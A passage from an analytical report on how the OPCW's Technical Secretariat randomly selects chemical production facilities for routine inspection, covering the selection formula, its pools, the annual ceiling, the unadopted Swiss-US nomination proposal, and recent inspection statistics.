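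Large and small producers would naturally divide over whether to give states or sites equal chances of selection. India had 602 declared OCPFs in 2023, more than ten times the 2024 average. It would host about two inspections a year if states had equal chances and nearly 19 if sites did. Its interest is therefore close to that of other large producers, rich or poor, and opposed to that of a fellow Non-Aligned Movement member with three sites.

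Countries also differ in the risk their plants pose. If inspections followed the relevance scores, countries whose companies make drugs and pesticides in adaptable plants, including both Switzerland and India, would host more inspections, while countries with the same number of bulk solvent producers would host fewer.

These differences make it hard for any large group to agree on a joint position on site selection. The Non-Aligned Movement played a growing role alongside the Convention's five regional groups at the 2008 Review Conference, according to a conference report by CBW Events, a project that records developments in chemical and biological weapons control. The Movement's members can unite more easily behind a demand for a hierarchy of chemicals or for non-discrimination than behind a formula that would send more inspectors to some of them and fewer to others.

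### Why the interim method has lasted

A permanent method requires the Conference to agree on proposals by states. The treaty allows the Conference to vote on matters of substance if it cannot reach consensus, but many members dislike doing so. In 2023 the Non-Aligned Movement (NAM) and China called consensus the right approach, and in 2026 they still regretted a 2021 decision on a different subject that the Conference had taken by vote. While members remain reluctant to vote, a few dissatisfied governments can hold up a permanent method. They could also use the issue in bargaining, as the US State Department thought NAM might do in the dispute over Schedule 2 mixtures.

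Pfirter's change in 2007 removed the most obvious unfairness without waiting for an agreement. Countries with a handful of sites no longer had to host as many inspections as the largest producers, so they had less reason to press for a permanent solution. The annual ceiling protected large producers, and the formula gave them fewer inspections than strictly proportional selection would have. For many governments, reopening the talks risked a worse result.

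The word "interim" probably also helped. A government could tolerate the method without conceding that it correctly interpreted "equitable geographical distribution", and could return to its own interpretation later. Governments were not forced to decide, because the treaty sets no deadline for the Conference to approve a permanent method, and inspections continued in the meantime.

The Secretariat can adjust the weight given to geography and relevance on its own authority, as it did in 2007 and 2011. Both times, however, it acted after long consultations and made changes that most governments would accept.

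## How the selection formula works

The interim method gives every inspectable OCPF a probability of selection based on a compromise between geography and relevance. The present version dates from 2011. Staff sort the sites into pools, set the number of inspections for each pool and calculate each site's probability. A computer program then draws the sites. If the draw would give a country more inspections than the treaty allows, the Secretariat moves the excess elsewhere.

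### The data behind the draw

The Secretariat makes the draw late in the year before the inspections. For 2022 it used the declarations it held on 5 November 2021, according to the OPCW. Those declarations covered production in 2020, so a site inspected in December 2022 was selected because of what it had made about two years earlier. By then the company might have changed its products or stopped making organic chemicals.

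Gulay and Forman described the final steps to diplomats in 2015. After the trial selections, staff check how the results are spread across pools and countries, make any necessary corrections to the data and then freeze it. The Director-General runs the program, and the official list goes to the branch that plans industry inspections. The freeze is an important safeguard because anyone who could keep adjusting the data, or rerun the program until it produced a convenient list, would in effect be choosing the sites.

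### Four pools

The Secretariat first puts the sites that inspectors have already visited into pool D. It then divides each country's remaining sites into thirds by score. The highest-scoring third goes into pool A, the middle third into pool B and the lowest third into pool C. Each pool combines the sites of all countries.

The OPCW's 2011 note includes rounding rules for countries whose number of uninspected sites does not divide evenly by three. The Secretariat rounds to the nearest whole number for pool A, up for pool B and down for pool C. A country with ten uninspected sites therefore has three in pool A, four in pool B and three in pool C. If a country has only one uninspected site, that site goes into pool B however high its score, because one third rounds to zero for pool A and up to one for pool B.

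Sites in the same country with the same score must also go into the same pool. This can make the pools uneven, because many single-plant makers of bulk chemicals score exactly 1. If 20 of a country's 30 uninspected sites score 1, the Secretariat cannot split those 20 between pools B and C. The OPCW does not explain which pool they go into.

The Secretariat then divides the year's inspections among the pools. It sets aside a share for pool D, which is for repeat visits. That share was 5 per cent from 2005 to 2011 and had reached 15 per cent by 2013, and the OPCW raised it to 20 per cent in 2014. Of the remaining inspections, 85 per cent go to pool A, 10 per cent to pool B and 5 per cent to pool C. The Director-General reviews all these percentages every year.

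In 2015 the budget allowed 169 OCPF inspections, and there were 4,278 inspectable sites. The table shows what the percentages mean for an average site in each pool, assuming that inspectors had not yet visited 3,000 of the sites and that those 3,000 were divided into equal thirds.

| Pool | Sites | Inspections | Average chance of inspection in the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 115 | 11.5% |
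| B | 1,000 | 13 | 1.3% |
| C | 1,000 | 7 | 0.7% |
| D | 1,278 | 34 | 2.7% |

A site in pool A is on average about 16 times as likely to be inspected as one in pool C. The two ambassadors who led the 2011 consultations took the split of 85, 10 and 5 per cent from the Secretariat's simulations, which suggested that it would give "optimal results". The OPCW does not explain what made a result optimal.

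The Secretariat divides the uninspected sites into pools again each year, so sites in the lower pools move up over time. Suppose a country has nine uninspected sites, three each in pools A, B and C, and inspectors visit all three in pool A. Those three move to pool D, and the other six are divided into new thirds of two, so two sites from pool B move up to pool A. Most sites in a country with a dozen will reach pool A within a few years, but a low-scoring site in a country with a thousand could wait for decades.

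### Points for each country

Within a pool, the Secretariat calculates two sets of points for every country that has at least one site there:

Geographical points = 1 + √n / 2

Technical points = 1 + √S / 2

Here n is the number of the country's sites in the pool, and S is the sum of their relevance scores. The Secretariat uses the geographical points to apply "equitable geographical distribution" and the technical points to account for what it knows about the sites.

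The Secretariat then calculates each country's share of the pool's total geographical points and its share of the total technical points. The average of the two shares is the probability that a single draw from the pool will pick a site in that country. Geography and relevance therefore have equal weight at this stage, although relevance has already determined which pool each uninspected site is in.

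PSF plants have no inspection quota of their own. According to FAS's copy of Part IX, the Conference could have decided how to divide inspection resources between these plants and other facilities, and the division is otherwise left to the Secretariat's expertise. In the formula, having a PSF plant makes a site more likely to be selected only by raising its score.

The Secretariat calculates how many inspections a country can expect in a year by multiplying the country's probability in each pool by the number of draws from that pool and adding the results. Suppose a country's probabilities in 2015 were 6 per cent in pool A, 5 per cent in pool B, 4 per cent in pool C and 3 per cent in pool D. With 115, 13, 7 and 34 draws from those pools, it could expect 6.9, 0.65, 0.28 and 1.02 inspections, a total of nearly nine. Most countries' totals depend heavily on pool A if they still have uninspected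 sites in it.

### One draw with three countries

The table shows the calculation for a single draw from a pool of three countries, which have 400, 25 and 1 sites. Every site has a score of 16, which makes the square roots easy to calculate. A site with three plants that together make a few thousand tonnes of alcohols would have a similar score.

| | 400 sites | 25 sites | 1 site |
|---|---|---|---|
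| Geographical points | 11 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Share of geographical points | 68.8% | 21.9% | 9.4% |
| Sum of relevance scores | 6,400 | 400 | 16 |
| Technical points | 41 | 11 | 3 |
| Share of technical points | 74.5% | 20.0% | 5.5% |
| Country's chance in the draw | 71.6% | 20.9% | 7.4% |
| Chance for each site | 0.18% | 0.84% | 7.4% |

For the largest country, √400 is 20, half of that is 10, and adding 1 gives 11 geographical points. The three countries have 16 points in total, so the largest country's share is 11/16, or 68.8 per cent. For its technical points, √6,400 is 80, half of that is 40, and adding 1 gives 41 out of a total of 55.

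The largest country is nearly ten times as likely to be selected as the smallest, but it has 400 times as many sites. The smallest country's only site is therefore about 41 times as likely to be selected as any one site in the largest country. If the three countries had equal chances, each would have a 33.3 per cent chance, and the smallest country's site would be 400 times as likely to be selected as any one site in the largest. If all sites had equal chances, the countries' chances, from largest to smallest, would be 93.9, 5.9 and 0.2 per cent.

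A real pool contains dozens of countries, so all the percentages are much smaller, but the pattern is similar.

### What the square root does

Each extra site adds less to a country's points than the one before, because the number of sites has to quadruple for √n to double. The constant 1 narrows the gap between countries further, because every country in the pool gets it however many sites it has. A country with one site has 1.5 geographical points, while a country with 16 has 3, one with 100 has 6 and one with 400 has 11.

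The technical points rise more steeply, from 3 to 41 in the example. When scores are high, the constant adds little to the total, and the square root determines nearly all of it. A large country whose plants have high scores therefore hosts more inspections than an equally large country whose plants produce bulk solvents.

The square root also affects how much a government stands to lose by declaring another site. A country that goes from 400 sites to 401 in a pool gains about 0.012 geographical points, an increase of about 0.1 per cent, while one that goes from one site to two gains 0.2 points, or 14 per cent. Large producers therefore have almost no reason to leave a plant off the list to avoid inspections elsewhere in the country, though they might still want to keep inspectors away from that plant.

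The OPCW's 2011 note does not explain why the Secretariat chose a square root or set the constant at 1. A cube root or a larger constant would also have fallen between giving countries equal chances and giving sites equal chances, but would have sent fewer inspections to large producers and more to small ones. The choice is best understood as a political compromise with a simple formula.

### From a country's chance to a site's chance

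The Secretariat divides the geographical half of a country's probability equally among its sites. It divides the technical half in proportion to the sites' scores, so a site with a tenth of the country's total score receives a tenth of that half. In the worked example every site has the same score, so all the sites in a country receive equal shares of both halves.

Sites in the same country have different chances of selection when their scores differ. Suppose the country with 25 sites has 24 that score 49 and one that scores 1,176, while the other two countries stay as they were. The high-scoring site would have about a 9.6 per cent chance in each draw, and each of the others about 0.8 per cent. Its score is 24 times as high, but it is only about 12 times as likely to be drawn, because the geographical half of the formula does not depend on scores.

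For sites in different countries, the number of sites in each country can easily affect the odds of selection more than the scores do. If all the sites in the two larger countries scored 100 and the lone site scored 1, the lone site would still be nearly 29 times as likely to be drawn as any one site in the largest country. The lone site could be a single plant that makes acetic acid, and the others could be multipurpose pesticide plants.

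The Secretariat found that relevance scores have little effect within a pool. This is probably due in large part to low-scoring sites that have a high chance of selection because they are their country's only site in the pool, or nearly so. Pool A contains the top third of each country's uninspected sites, so a country with only two, three or four such sites usually has one of them there, even if it scores very low. In the selection for 2022, sites that scored below 10 made up 14 per cent of the sites in pool A but 25 per cent of those selected from it, according to the OPCW.

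The OPCW calls the present method a "one-step methodology" because the program no longer draws a country before it draws a site. The number of steps does not by itself change a site's chance of selection. Drawing a country with a probability of 71.6 per cent and then one of its 400 identical sites gives each site the same 0.18 per cent chance.

### The annual ceiling

The annual ceiling on a country's Schedule 3 and OCPF inspections combined is three plus 5 per cent of the sites it has declared in the two categories, or 20, whichever is lower. The ceiling reaches 20 at 340 declared sites, since 5 per cent of 340 is 17.

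| Declared sites | Three plus 5 per cent | Ceiling | Ceiling as a share of sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 4 | 20% |
| 100 | 8 | 8 | 8% |
| 340 | 20 | 20 | 5.9% |
| 600 | 33 | 20 | 3.3% |
| 1,000 | 53 | 20 | 2% |

The ceiling on annual inspections in a country is calculated from the number of sites it declares, including those that produce too little to be inspected. Once a country has 340 declared sites, the ceiling stays at 20 however many more it declares. If the number grew from 1,000 to 2,000, the maximum share that inspectors could visit in a year would fall from 2 per cent to 1 per cent.

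The formula does not include the ceiling, so the draw can select too many sites in a country. If the program picks 26 OCPFs in a country that is also due for two Schedule 3 inspections, the total is 28, and eight inspections must be moved. The OPCW says the Secretariat reallocates them to other countries "according to the order of the selection process". It does not explain further, but staff presumably work down an ordered list and skip any country that has reached its limit.

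Reallocation weakens the link between a country's number of sites and its number of inspections. For 2022, the correlation between inspectable sites and sites selected was 0.98 before reallocation and 0.89 after, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Reallocation can also move inspections to less relevant sites. The OPCW reported that inspectors visited slightly more medium-scoring sites in 2014 than they would have without the ceiling. However, more countries receive an inspection.

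The ceiling also means that if a large producer has hosted its twentieth inspection by October, its government knows that inspectors cannot make another routine visit to an OCPF or Schedule 3 site there before January. The Secretariat can reduce this problem by saving one or two of the country's inspections for December.

### Why the draw is random

Part IX requires the Secretariat to select sites at random and suggests using "specially designed computer software." If the few inspections each year always went to the highest-scoring sites, a government that wanted to cheat could pick a site that would never be inspected, because the formula is public and governments know what they have declared.

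An inspection game, a model in which an inspector chooses where to look and a violator chooses where to cheat, can make the argument more exact. Suppose the inspector can visit only one of two sites. Secret production would be worth 10 to the violator at an adaptable site and 4 at a less adaptable one, but nothing if the inspector catches it. If the inspector always visits the adaptable site, the violator can use the other and gain 4. If the inspector chooses by coin toss, the result is even worse for the inspector, because the violator would use the adaptable site and gain 5 on average.

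The inspector does best by visiting the adaptable site five times out of seven, or about 71 per cent. The violator then expects to gain about 2.9 at either site, so knowing the probabilities does not help the violator choose between them. The best plan favours the more dangerous site but leaves the other at some risk of a visit. The OPCW gives much the same reason for dividing inspections among the pools, saying that the split "strikes a balance between targeting and the deterrence factor of inspections".

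The best mix depends on how much more useful the adaptable site is and on what the violator loses if caught, so the game does not show that 85, 10 and 5 per cent are the right figures. With a penalty of 30 in the same units, the inspector should visit the adaptable site only 54 per cent of the time, and the violator would no longer gain by cheating at either site. Nobody has reliable numbers for these quantities at real chemical plants.

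Real inspections are also much less frequent than in the game. If an inspection always exposed a violation, then at the average inspection chances in the 2015 example, a year of cheating at a pool A site would be worth the risk only if the loss from getting caught were less than about eight times the gain from success. At a pool C site, the threshold would be about 140 times the gain. The heavy emphasis on pool A therefore makes sense only if pool C sites are far harder to use for weapons, which depends on how accurate the relevance scores are.

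Even these figures overstate the inspectors' chances of catching a violator. Inspectors arrive after five days' notice, stay for a day and rarely take samples, so they could miss a violation. A violator could also use a plant that the government has never declared, which cannot be selected for inspection. Deterring violations at declared sites is still useful, since it may push a violator towards building a secret plant, which takes time and money and which foreign intelligence agencies might detect.

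Random selection has two other advantages that do not depend on the game. An inspected government has less reason to think that someone in The Hague singled it out, and other governments have less reason to lobby for or against particular visits. The Secretariat also knows each site's probability of selection, so it could use the inspection results to estimate how common certain errors are among uninspected sites, which it could not do with a hand-picked list of suspicious sites.

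### Mixed sites and the 2014 rule

Some sites fall under more than one part of the treaty. A pesticide site, for example, might make a Schedule 2 chemical in one plant and thousands of tonnes of unscheduled DOCs in three others. Under the original 2011 method, the Secretariat would treat the site as an uninspected OCPF even after inspectors had visited it because of its Schedule 2 plant. The site might well be in pool A because of its varied equipment, and receive another visit soon afterwards.

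The Secretariat changed this in July 2014. If inspectors have visited a mixed site under any of the industry rules, the Secretariat now counts it as previously inspected when it draws OCPFs and Schedule 3 sites. For the OCPF draw, the site goes into pool D. In the 2015 example, this would lower its average annual chance of selection from 11.5 to 2.7 per cent. The site remains eligible, but the OPCW expects it to be selected less often.

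The rule spares companies repeated visits and leaves more inspections for uninspected sites. This fits the industry inspection guidelines that the Executive Council adopted in October 2011, which give those sites priority. Its weakness is that a Schedule 2 inspection concentrates on the plants that handle the Schedule 2 chemical. Inspectors may have seen little of the other three plants, even though the rule treats the whole site as inspected. Mixed sites are also likely to be among the more relevant, since their staff already work with a chemical on the treaty's lists.

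The Secretariat still used the rule in 2024, when it selected the year's OCPFs and Schedule 3 sites, according to the OPCW.

### The changes of 2019

The Council's 2011 guidelines also set two aims for the spread of inspections. Each year, at least half of the countries with inspectable industrial facilities, and if possible 60 per cent, should receive an industry inspection. No country should go more than about eight years between inspections. The equations do not guarantee either result, so the Secretariat has to check afterwards.

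By 2019 it had reason to worry about the first aim. According to the OPCW, the number of countries that received OCPF inspections fell from 47 in 2016 to 42 in 2017 and 40 in 2018. The number fell again to 37 in 2019. Four more countries hosted only inspections under the schedules that year, which brought the total to 41 out of 79, or just under 52 per cent.

The pools contribute to this decline. Once inspectors have visited every OCPF in a small country, all its sites are in pool D, so the country cannot be selected in the draws from pools A, B and C. About four-fifths of inspections come from those three pools, and those inspections go increasingly to countries that still have uninspected sites.

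Small countries also had a particular reason to complain about repeat visits. In the year after an inspection, a site's relevance score falls to a tenth of its previous value, but this lowers only the technical half of the formula and leaves the geographical half unchanged. If the lone site in the worked example were in pool D and its score fell from 16 to 1.6, its chance in a draw would fall from 7.4 to 6.2 per cent, or by about a sixth. Inspectors could therefore return quickly to a country's only OCPF, whereas they were unlikely to return soon to any particular site in a country with hundreds.

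In the Industry Cluster that year, governments discussed the selection method, the frequency of OCPF inspections and a proposal by Argentina on how the Secretariat applied the method. The Secretariat then changed the method so that a recently inspected site was less likely to be selected again soon. The OPCW's annual reports on selection describe the purpose and effects of the change but do not give the revised equations. The average gap between inspections of the same site was much longer in the plans for 2020 and later years, although the OPCW acknowledges that a site can still be inspected again after a short gap.

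The change also spread inspections more widely at first. The plan for 2020 included OCPF inspections in 46 countries, nine more than inspectors had visited in 2019. The Secretariat warned in February 2020 that this was unlikely to last, and the plan for 2021 covered only 40. The change affects only how the Secretariat chooses among previously inspected sites, so it cannot give small countries new sites for the other pools.

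The longer gaps also weaken deterrence. If a government can be fairly confident that inspectors will not return for several years, a newly inspected site becomes a safer place to cheat. The remaining chance of an early return limits this advantage, which is a good reason for the Secretariat not to rule out quick repeat inspections.

As far as the published record shows, the Secretariat still uses the 2011 method with the changes of 2014 and 2019. The Industry Cluster still had the method's performance on its agenda in 2024, but the OPCW's report for that year does not mention a new formula. In the Sussex Harvard Information Bank's online catalogue, *OPCW institutional documents*, none of the 25 newest entries, dated from 14 September to 2 November 2026, has a title about site selection. This is weak evidence, because the catalogue is incomplete and a change could appear in a document with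 a more general title.

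## Proposals by states, the factor never agreed

The interim method uses two of the three weighting factors in Part IX. The third, "proposals by States Parties" in paragraph 11(c), would give governments some influence over which sites inspectors visit in other countries. It has never affected a draw, because the Conference has not decided how governments should make proposals.

### A decision due by April 2000

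Paragraph 25 of Part IX, in FAS's copy, required the Conference to decide on the basis for proposals at its regular session in the third year after the treaty entered into force, with advice from the Executive Council. That year ended in April 2000, so governments should have settled the rules just before OCPF inspections began. The paragraph's only indication of what the rules might contain is the phrase "e.g. regional", which could mean that each regional group would make a joint proposal, or that governments would propose regions instead of individual countries.

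Missing the deadline had a lasting effect because paragraph 25 does not let the Secretariat decide instead, whereas paragraph 24 does for the division of inspections between PSF plants and other facilities. The Secretariat has therefore left proposals out.

In its 2011 note, the OPCW said the selection method was still an interim measure because of this omission. The OPCW still called it interim in March 2023, and there is no public record of an agreement since.

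### The Swiss and American proposal

To fill the gap, Switzerland and the United States proposed a selection method that included all three factors. The US delegation explained it at a workshop in The Hague on 5 February 2004, according to the delegation's own cable. The US Embassy in The Hague reported that the proposal had progressed slowly, partly because most of the diplomats had no technical background and did not follow the mathematics.

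Each country had a geographic weight based on its number of inspectable OCPFs. These weights would shift some inspections from countries with small industries to countries with large ones, but not so many that the largest producers would struggle to handle them.

The Secretariat would then distribute 100 points among sites, based on the information it held. No site could receive more than 5 points and no country more than 15, so the Secretariat would have to spread them over at least 20 sites in at least seven countries.

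Finally, any government could distribute 100 nomination points by whatever method it liked. The nomination factor was the average of all the submissions. The US account mentions no limit on points per site or per country, so a government could apparently put all 100 on one factory.

To nominate sites carefully, a government would have to request and compare the declarations for all of the roughly 4,000 OCPFs that were inspectable at the time. The Americans suggested that governments with few staff could follow a simple rule instead. A government could give its points to PSF sites in the five countries on its borders, to the ten countries with the most declarable OCPFs, or to the same sites as the Secretariat.

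The last of these rules would add no information and only strengthen the Secretariat's preferences. Under the border rule, a country's score would depend on how many neighbours it had, not on what its factories could make. If 25 governments each gave 20 points to each of five neighbours, a country bordering nine of them would receive 7.2 per cent of the nomination factor, while an island state would receive nothing.

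The Americans also handed out a trial form. Fifteen of the roughly 45 people at the workshop completed it, and their choices ranged from PSF sites in one regional group to a list of particular countries. In actual use, nominations would have full weight only if at least 25 governments took part, so submissions from 15 would not have been enough.

### What collusion could achieve

The minimum of 25 governments was a defence against collusion, in which several governments agree to give their points to one country. If 25 governments take part and five of them each put all 100 of their points on the same country, it receives 500 of the 2,500 points, or 20 per cent of the nomination factor. If only eight governments take part and five of them collude, the share is 62.5 per cent.

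The US account gives no formula for reducing the weight when fewer than 25 governments take part. A simple one would reduce it proportionally, so that eight submissions had 8/25 of the full weight. The last column of the table shows the effect.

| Governments colluding | Governments taking part | Target's share of the nomination factor | Equivalent share at full weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 62.5% | 20% |
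| 5 | 25 | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 100 | 5% | 5% |

Under this formula, five governments could never achieve more than the equivalent of 20 per cent, because the lower weight would exactly offset their larger share of the submissions. But 20 per cent is still a lot for one country. If the three factors were weighted equally, it would add 6.7 percentage points to the country's chance in each draw, or nearly seven inspections per 100 draws.

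The limits on the Secretariat's points would have protected better against collusion if they had also applied to governments. If each government could assign no more than 15 points to any one country, five colluding governments out of 25 could give their target only 3 per cent of the nomination factor.

The treaty's annual ceiling would also limit how many inspections collusion could bring on a country. A country that has declared 40 OCPFs and Schedule 3 sites, for example, cannot receive more than five inspections of such sites in a year, however many points other governments give it.

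A single government could greatly raise one factory's chance of inspection. Suppose 25 governments take part, nominations make up a third of the weighting, and the program draws sites directly from a single pool. If one government puts all its points on one factory, that factory receives 4 per cent of the nomination factor, which gives it a 1.3 per cent chance of selection in each draw. Over 100 draws, nominations alone would give it about a 74 per cent chance of inspection, compared with 2.5 per cent for an average site among 4,000. If 100 governments took part, the chance would still be about 28 per cent. With 25 governments and a limit of five points per site, it would be about 6 per cent.

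### Objections from Italy, Brazil and India

The afternoon of the workshop was for political questions. Italy was strongly concerned that the process would become politicized if the Secretariat and governments could allocate points against individual countries. Brazil insisted that any method respect the treaty's Confidentiality Annex, which protects sensitive information. India, the most vocal, questioned why the method would select a country before a site and why the weighting factors, especially geography, would count at both stages.

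The US delegation recorded no reply to any of the three. It reported that its expert, James Bradley, had already answered questions about confidentiality, collusion and the two stages, but it did not report his answers.

Averaging and the minimum of 25 governments partly answered Italy's objections by making collusion harder. They did not address its wider concern that any nomination singles someone out. Many delegations shared this concern when the talks resumed in March, according to a second cable from US Embassy The Hague (2004). Delegates considered letting governments nominate types of site or activities of concern, without naming countries or regional groups. They also asked whether the Secretariat could keep using A14 to distribute its own points, and whether those points should count as much as the governments'.

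Brazil had good grounds for caution, because governments would need to know more about each other's industries to nominate sites sensibly. Governments can ask for the lists of declared sites, but the paragraph on sharing the lists does not specifically mention output ranges or details of PSF plants. A rule for nominating PSF sites might therefore rely on information that some governments did not want to share. Protection of shared information was also uneven. By the end of 2003, only 54 members, about a third, had told the Secretariat how they handled the confidential information it sent them, according to the Harvard Sussex Program's *The CBW Conventions Bulletin* (2004).

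India's worry about counting geography twice was less serious than it sounds, because once the draw has selected a country, all the remaining candidates are in that country. Geography can then only make those sites' chances more equal, not favour large or small countries a second time. India later got the simpler procedure it seemed to want when the Secretariat stopped drawing a country first, although geography still affects the odds for both countries and sites.

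Independent accounts from the time are little help in checking the American version. The Harvard Sussex Program's summary of the Executive Council's March 2004 session covers several industry issues but not site selection. *Chemical and biological warfare developments and arms control*, a review of 2004 by Guthrie, Hart and Kuhlau, reports no agreement on site selection. The US delegation was promoting the proposal, so its description of the workshop as a success deserves some scepticism, though it had less reason to exaggerate the objections.

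Guthrie and colleagues report that governments did settle another dispute over industry that year, agreeing on when to declare Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals that a plant makes and immediately uses up. The question had been open since the early 1990s. The agreement applied the same definition to every country, which is easier to accept than a system in which governments propose one another's plants for inspection.

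The Secretariat based its 2007 method on proposals from the industry consultations, according to the US State Department (2009). The method kept some of the ideas from the talks, including the extra weight for countries with more sites.

### What nominations could add

Nominations could bring in information that the Secretariat does not have. The Secretariat bases its relevance score on declarations, while a government might know from export licences, satellite images or its intelligence agencies that a factory has bought unusual equipment. The government would not have to prove or even explain its suspicion, because the points would only change the factory's chance of being selected.

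Nominations could also make the draw less predictable. A government that wanted to cheat could calculate the scores of its own sites, but it would not know where other governments had put their points if the Secretariat kept this secret. Secrecy would also make it easier for governments to target a rival's factories without justifying the choice. If the Secretariat published the points, collusion would be easier to spot, but governments with good intelligence might not nominate sites, in order to protect their sources.

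Unjustified nominations would do fairly limited harm, because OCPF inspections are short and companies can protect their trade secrets. Loss of trust in the draw could be a more lasting problem. A company can now tell its customers that a computer picked it for inspection at random. If governments could nominate sites, any inspection might look like a sign that somebody suspected the company.

A government could also use its points to draw inspectors away from a site. Because the budget fixes the number of inspections, raising one site's chance of selection lowers the chances of others. The government could nominate foreign factories, or harmless factories of its own whose inspection would count toward its annual ceiling. The US account mentions no rule against governments nominating their own sites.

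Nominating types of site, as delegates discussed in March 2004, would avoid some of these problems but lose much of the benefit. For example, if many governments favoured multipurpose plants that make phosphorus compounds, the Secretariat could get a similar result by adjusting its relevance score, provided that declarations identified such plants. Intelligence about a particular factory is useful only if a government can nominate that factory or its country, and Italy objected to such nominations.

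### Nominations and challenge inspections

A government with strong evidence can already request a challenge inspection, which is more powerful than a nomination. It leads to a visit, where a nomination would only raise the odds of one, and it is exempt from the limit of two visits a year to each OCPF. It can also reach a secret plant, whereas nominations could affect only the inspectable sites in the draw.

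Under Article IX of the treaty, the Executive Council can stop a challenge inspection request that it considers frivolous or abusive if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. The Swiss and American proposal, as the US delegation described it, included no review of nominations.

The drawback of a challenge inspection is that one government has to accuse another, and none has yet been willing to do so, even though the OPCW has prepared for such inspections. In March 2004, the Council noted a report on the Secretariat's readiness, covering inspectors, training, equipment and visas. In November of that year, Austria proposed that European Union countries work together on challenge inspections. The Secretariat still reports on its readiness, most recently in OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Better preparation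 does little to reduce the diplomatic damage of making an accusation.

Nominations would be most useful to a government whose suspicions are too weak to justify requesting a challenge inspection. However, the resulting visit would be an ordinary OCPF inspection, with five days' notice and probably no sampling. A violator might pass it, and the clean result would make a later request for a challenge inspection harder to justify.

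Nominations seem worth trying only with limits per site and per country, and with a ban on governments nominating their own sites. These limits would make harassment much harder but would also weaken the response to a real suspicion. With five points per site and 25 governments taking part, about ten governments would have to nominate the same factory to give it roughly an even chance of inspection over 100 draws. Ten governments could do this whether they shared an intelligence report or a political grievance.

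## Which states and sites have been selected

States' proposals do not affect the draw, so the results depend on how many sites each country has, how those sites score and whether the country reaches its annual ceiling. The Secretariat wants inspectors to favour the most relevant sites, reach many countries and visit uninspected sites. These aims are becoming harder to combine because most countries have almost no uninspected sites left, while a few large producers have hundreds.

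### The record since 2008

In 2008, the first year of the method that Pfirter announced in 2007, inspectors visited 118 OCPFs, seven of them in the United States. Under the old program, each state with OCPFs could have expected about 1.5 of those visits, and a given country would have had about a one-in-a-thousand chance of hosting seven or more. The US total supports the State Department's observation that inspections had shifted towards countries with more sites.

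Since the 2011 revision, the Secretariat has reported to governments on the method's performance, usually each February. The most recent public report seems to be from March 2023 and covers the selection for 2022. OPCW lists no such report among the Secretariat's public documents for the first half of 2024 or for January to March 2026. Both lists have gaps in their document numbers, so governments may still receive unpublished reports.

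The reports for 2021 and 2022 describe planned inspections more than completed ones. Because of the pandemic, OPCW carried out only 55 OCPF inspections in 2020 and 38 in 2021, although the budgets had allowed for 169 and 162. The Secretariat also carried unvisited sites over from the 2020 plan, so the sites inspected in 2021 came from two separate draws. Its report on that year analyses all 162 sites drawn for 2021, which is a sensible way to judge the draw but does not show where inspectors went.

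The 2022 budget allowed only 110 OCPF inspections, but the OPCW based its analysis on 162 selected sites, the number budgeted for 2021, because it thought results for 110 would not accurately reflect the method's performance. The 2022 percentages therefore describe a plan almost 50% larger than the budget allowed. This probably makes little difference to the share of relevant sites, since a smaller draw from the same pools should produce similar proportions, but it affects the number of countries more, because fewer inspections usually reach fewer countries.

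### How far the draw favours relevant sites

In the 2022 selection, sites with high relevance scores (100 or more) made up 22 per cent of inspectable OCPFs but 40 per cent of those chosen, or about 65 of 162. If all sites had had an equal chance of selection, about 36 high-scoring sites would have been expected.

This advantage was larger in the method's early years. In 2014, high-scoring sites' share of inspections was 2.8 times their share of inspectable sites, compared with 1.7 times in the plan for 2021 and 1.8 times in the plan for 2022. One likely reason is that inspectors have already visited the highest-scoring sites in many countries, so the top third of the remaining sites scores lower than it used to.

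The results look weaker inside pool A, which contains the top third of each country's uninspected sites and accounts for about 70 per cent of all inspections. The table compares the sites in the pool with those selected from it.

| | Low (below 10) | Medium (10 to under 100) | High (100 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In pool A, 2021 | 14% | 52% | 34% |
| Selected from pool A, 2021 | 24% | 38% | 38% |
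| In pool A, 2022 | 14% | 49% | 37% |
| Selected from pool A, 2022 | 25% | 33% | 42% |

In both years, low-scoring sites were the most likely to be selected. In 2022, a low-scoring site in pool A was about 1.6 times as likely to be chosen as a high-scoring one, and more than 2.5 times as likely as a medium-scoring one. Because this happened in two separate draws, it is unlikely to be due to chance.

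The OPCW does not break these figures down by country, so the cause can only be inferred. The most likely explanation is that a low-scoring site in a small country can be that country's only site in pool A and so receive the country's entire chance of selection. Medium-scoring sites are the least likely to be selected, probably because many are in large countries, where they share the country's chance with dozens or hundreds of other sites.

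An imaginary pool with a similar spread of countries shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose 20 countries have one site each, 15 have 20 each, and four have 150 each. The lone sites score 5 and all the others score 60. The lone sites make up about 2 per cent of the pool, but under the formula there is an 18 per cent chance that the first site drawn is one of them. With 113 draws in a year (70 per cent of 162), about two-thirds of the lone sites would be chosen.

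The OPCW's report finds that the score has little effect within a pool but still concludes that the method achieves its goals. Both can be true because most of the targeting comes from dividing the sites into pools. If the Secretariat had given every site in pool A an equal chance of selection, about 42 of the 113 or so it drew would have had high scores, compared with the actual figure of about 47. The weighting within the pool therefore added only five or six high-scoring sites, while it added about 12 low-scoring sites and removed about 18 with middling scores.

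The favourable conclusion also depends on an easy standard. The Secretariat compares the selected sites with all inspectable sites, so any method that gave some preference to high-scoring sites would pass. Comparing the current method with other ways of drawing sites from the same pools would be more useful, and the Secretariat could do this with the simulations it already runs.

The report contradicts itself about the direction of the effect. One of its findings is that the method selected relatively more low-scoring sites and relatively fewer high-scoring ones, but its conclusions state the opposite. Both passages also appear in the previous year's report, so the Secretariat may have copied them without checking them against the new figures. The totals for all pools support the conclusions about high-scoring sites. The pool A figures support the finding about low-scoring sites, but high-scoring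 sites also gained slightly in that pool.

### The guideline on how many countries to visit

Under the Executive Council's 2011 guideline, the Secretariat should arrange industry inspections each year in at least 50 per cent, and if possible 60 per cent, of the countries with inspectable facilities. That means at least 40, and preferably 48, of the 79 countries. Each country counts once, however many inspections it hosts and whether they take place at OCPFs or under any of the schedules.

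The table uses OPCW figures. The percentages for 2020 and 2025 assume 79 and 80 eligible countries.

| Year | Countries with OCPF inspections | Countries with any industry inspection | Share of eligible countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 37 | 41 | 52% |
| 2020 (plan) | 46 | 46 or more | 58% or more |
| 2021 (plan) | 40 | 44 | 56% |
| 2022 (plan) | 41 | 42 | 53% |
| 2025 | 39 or fewer | 39 | 49% |

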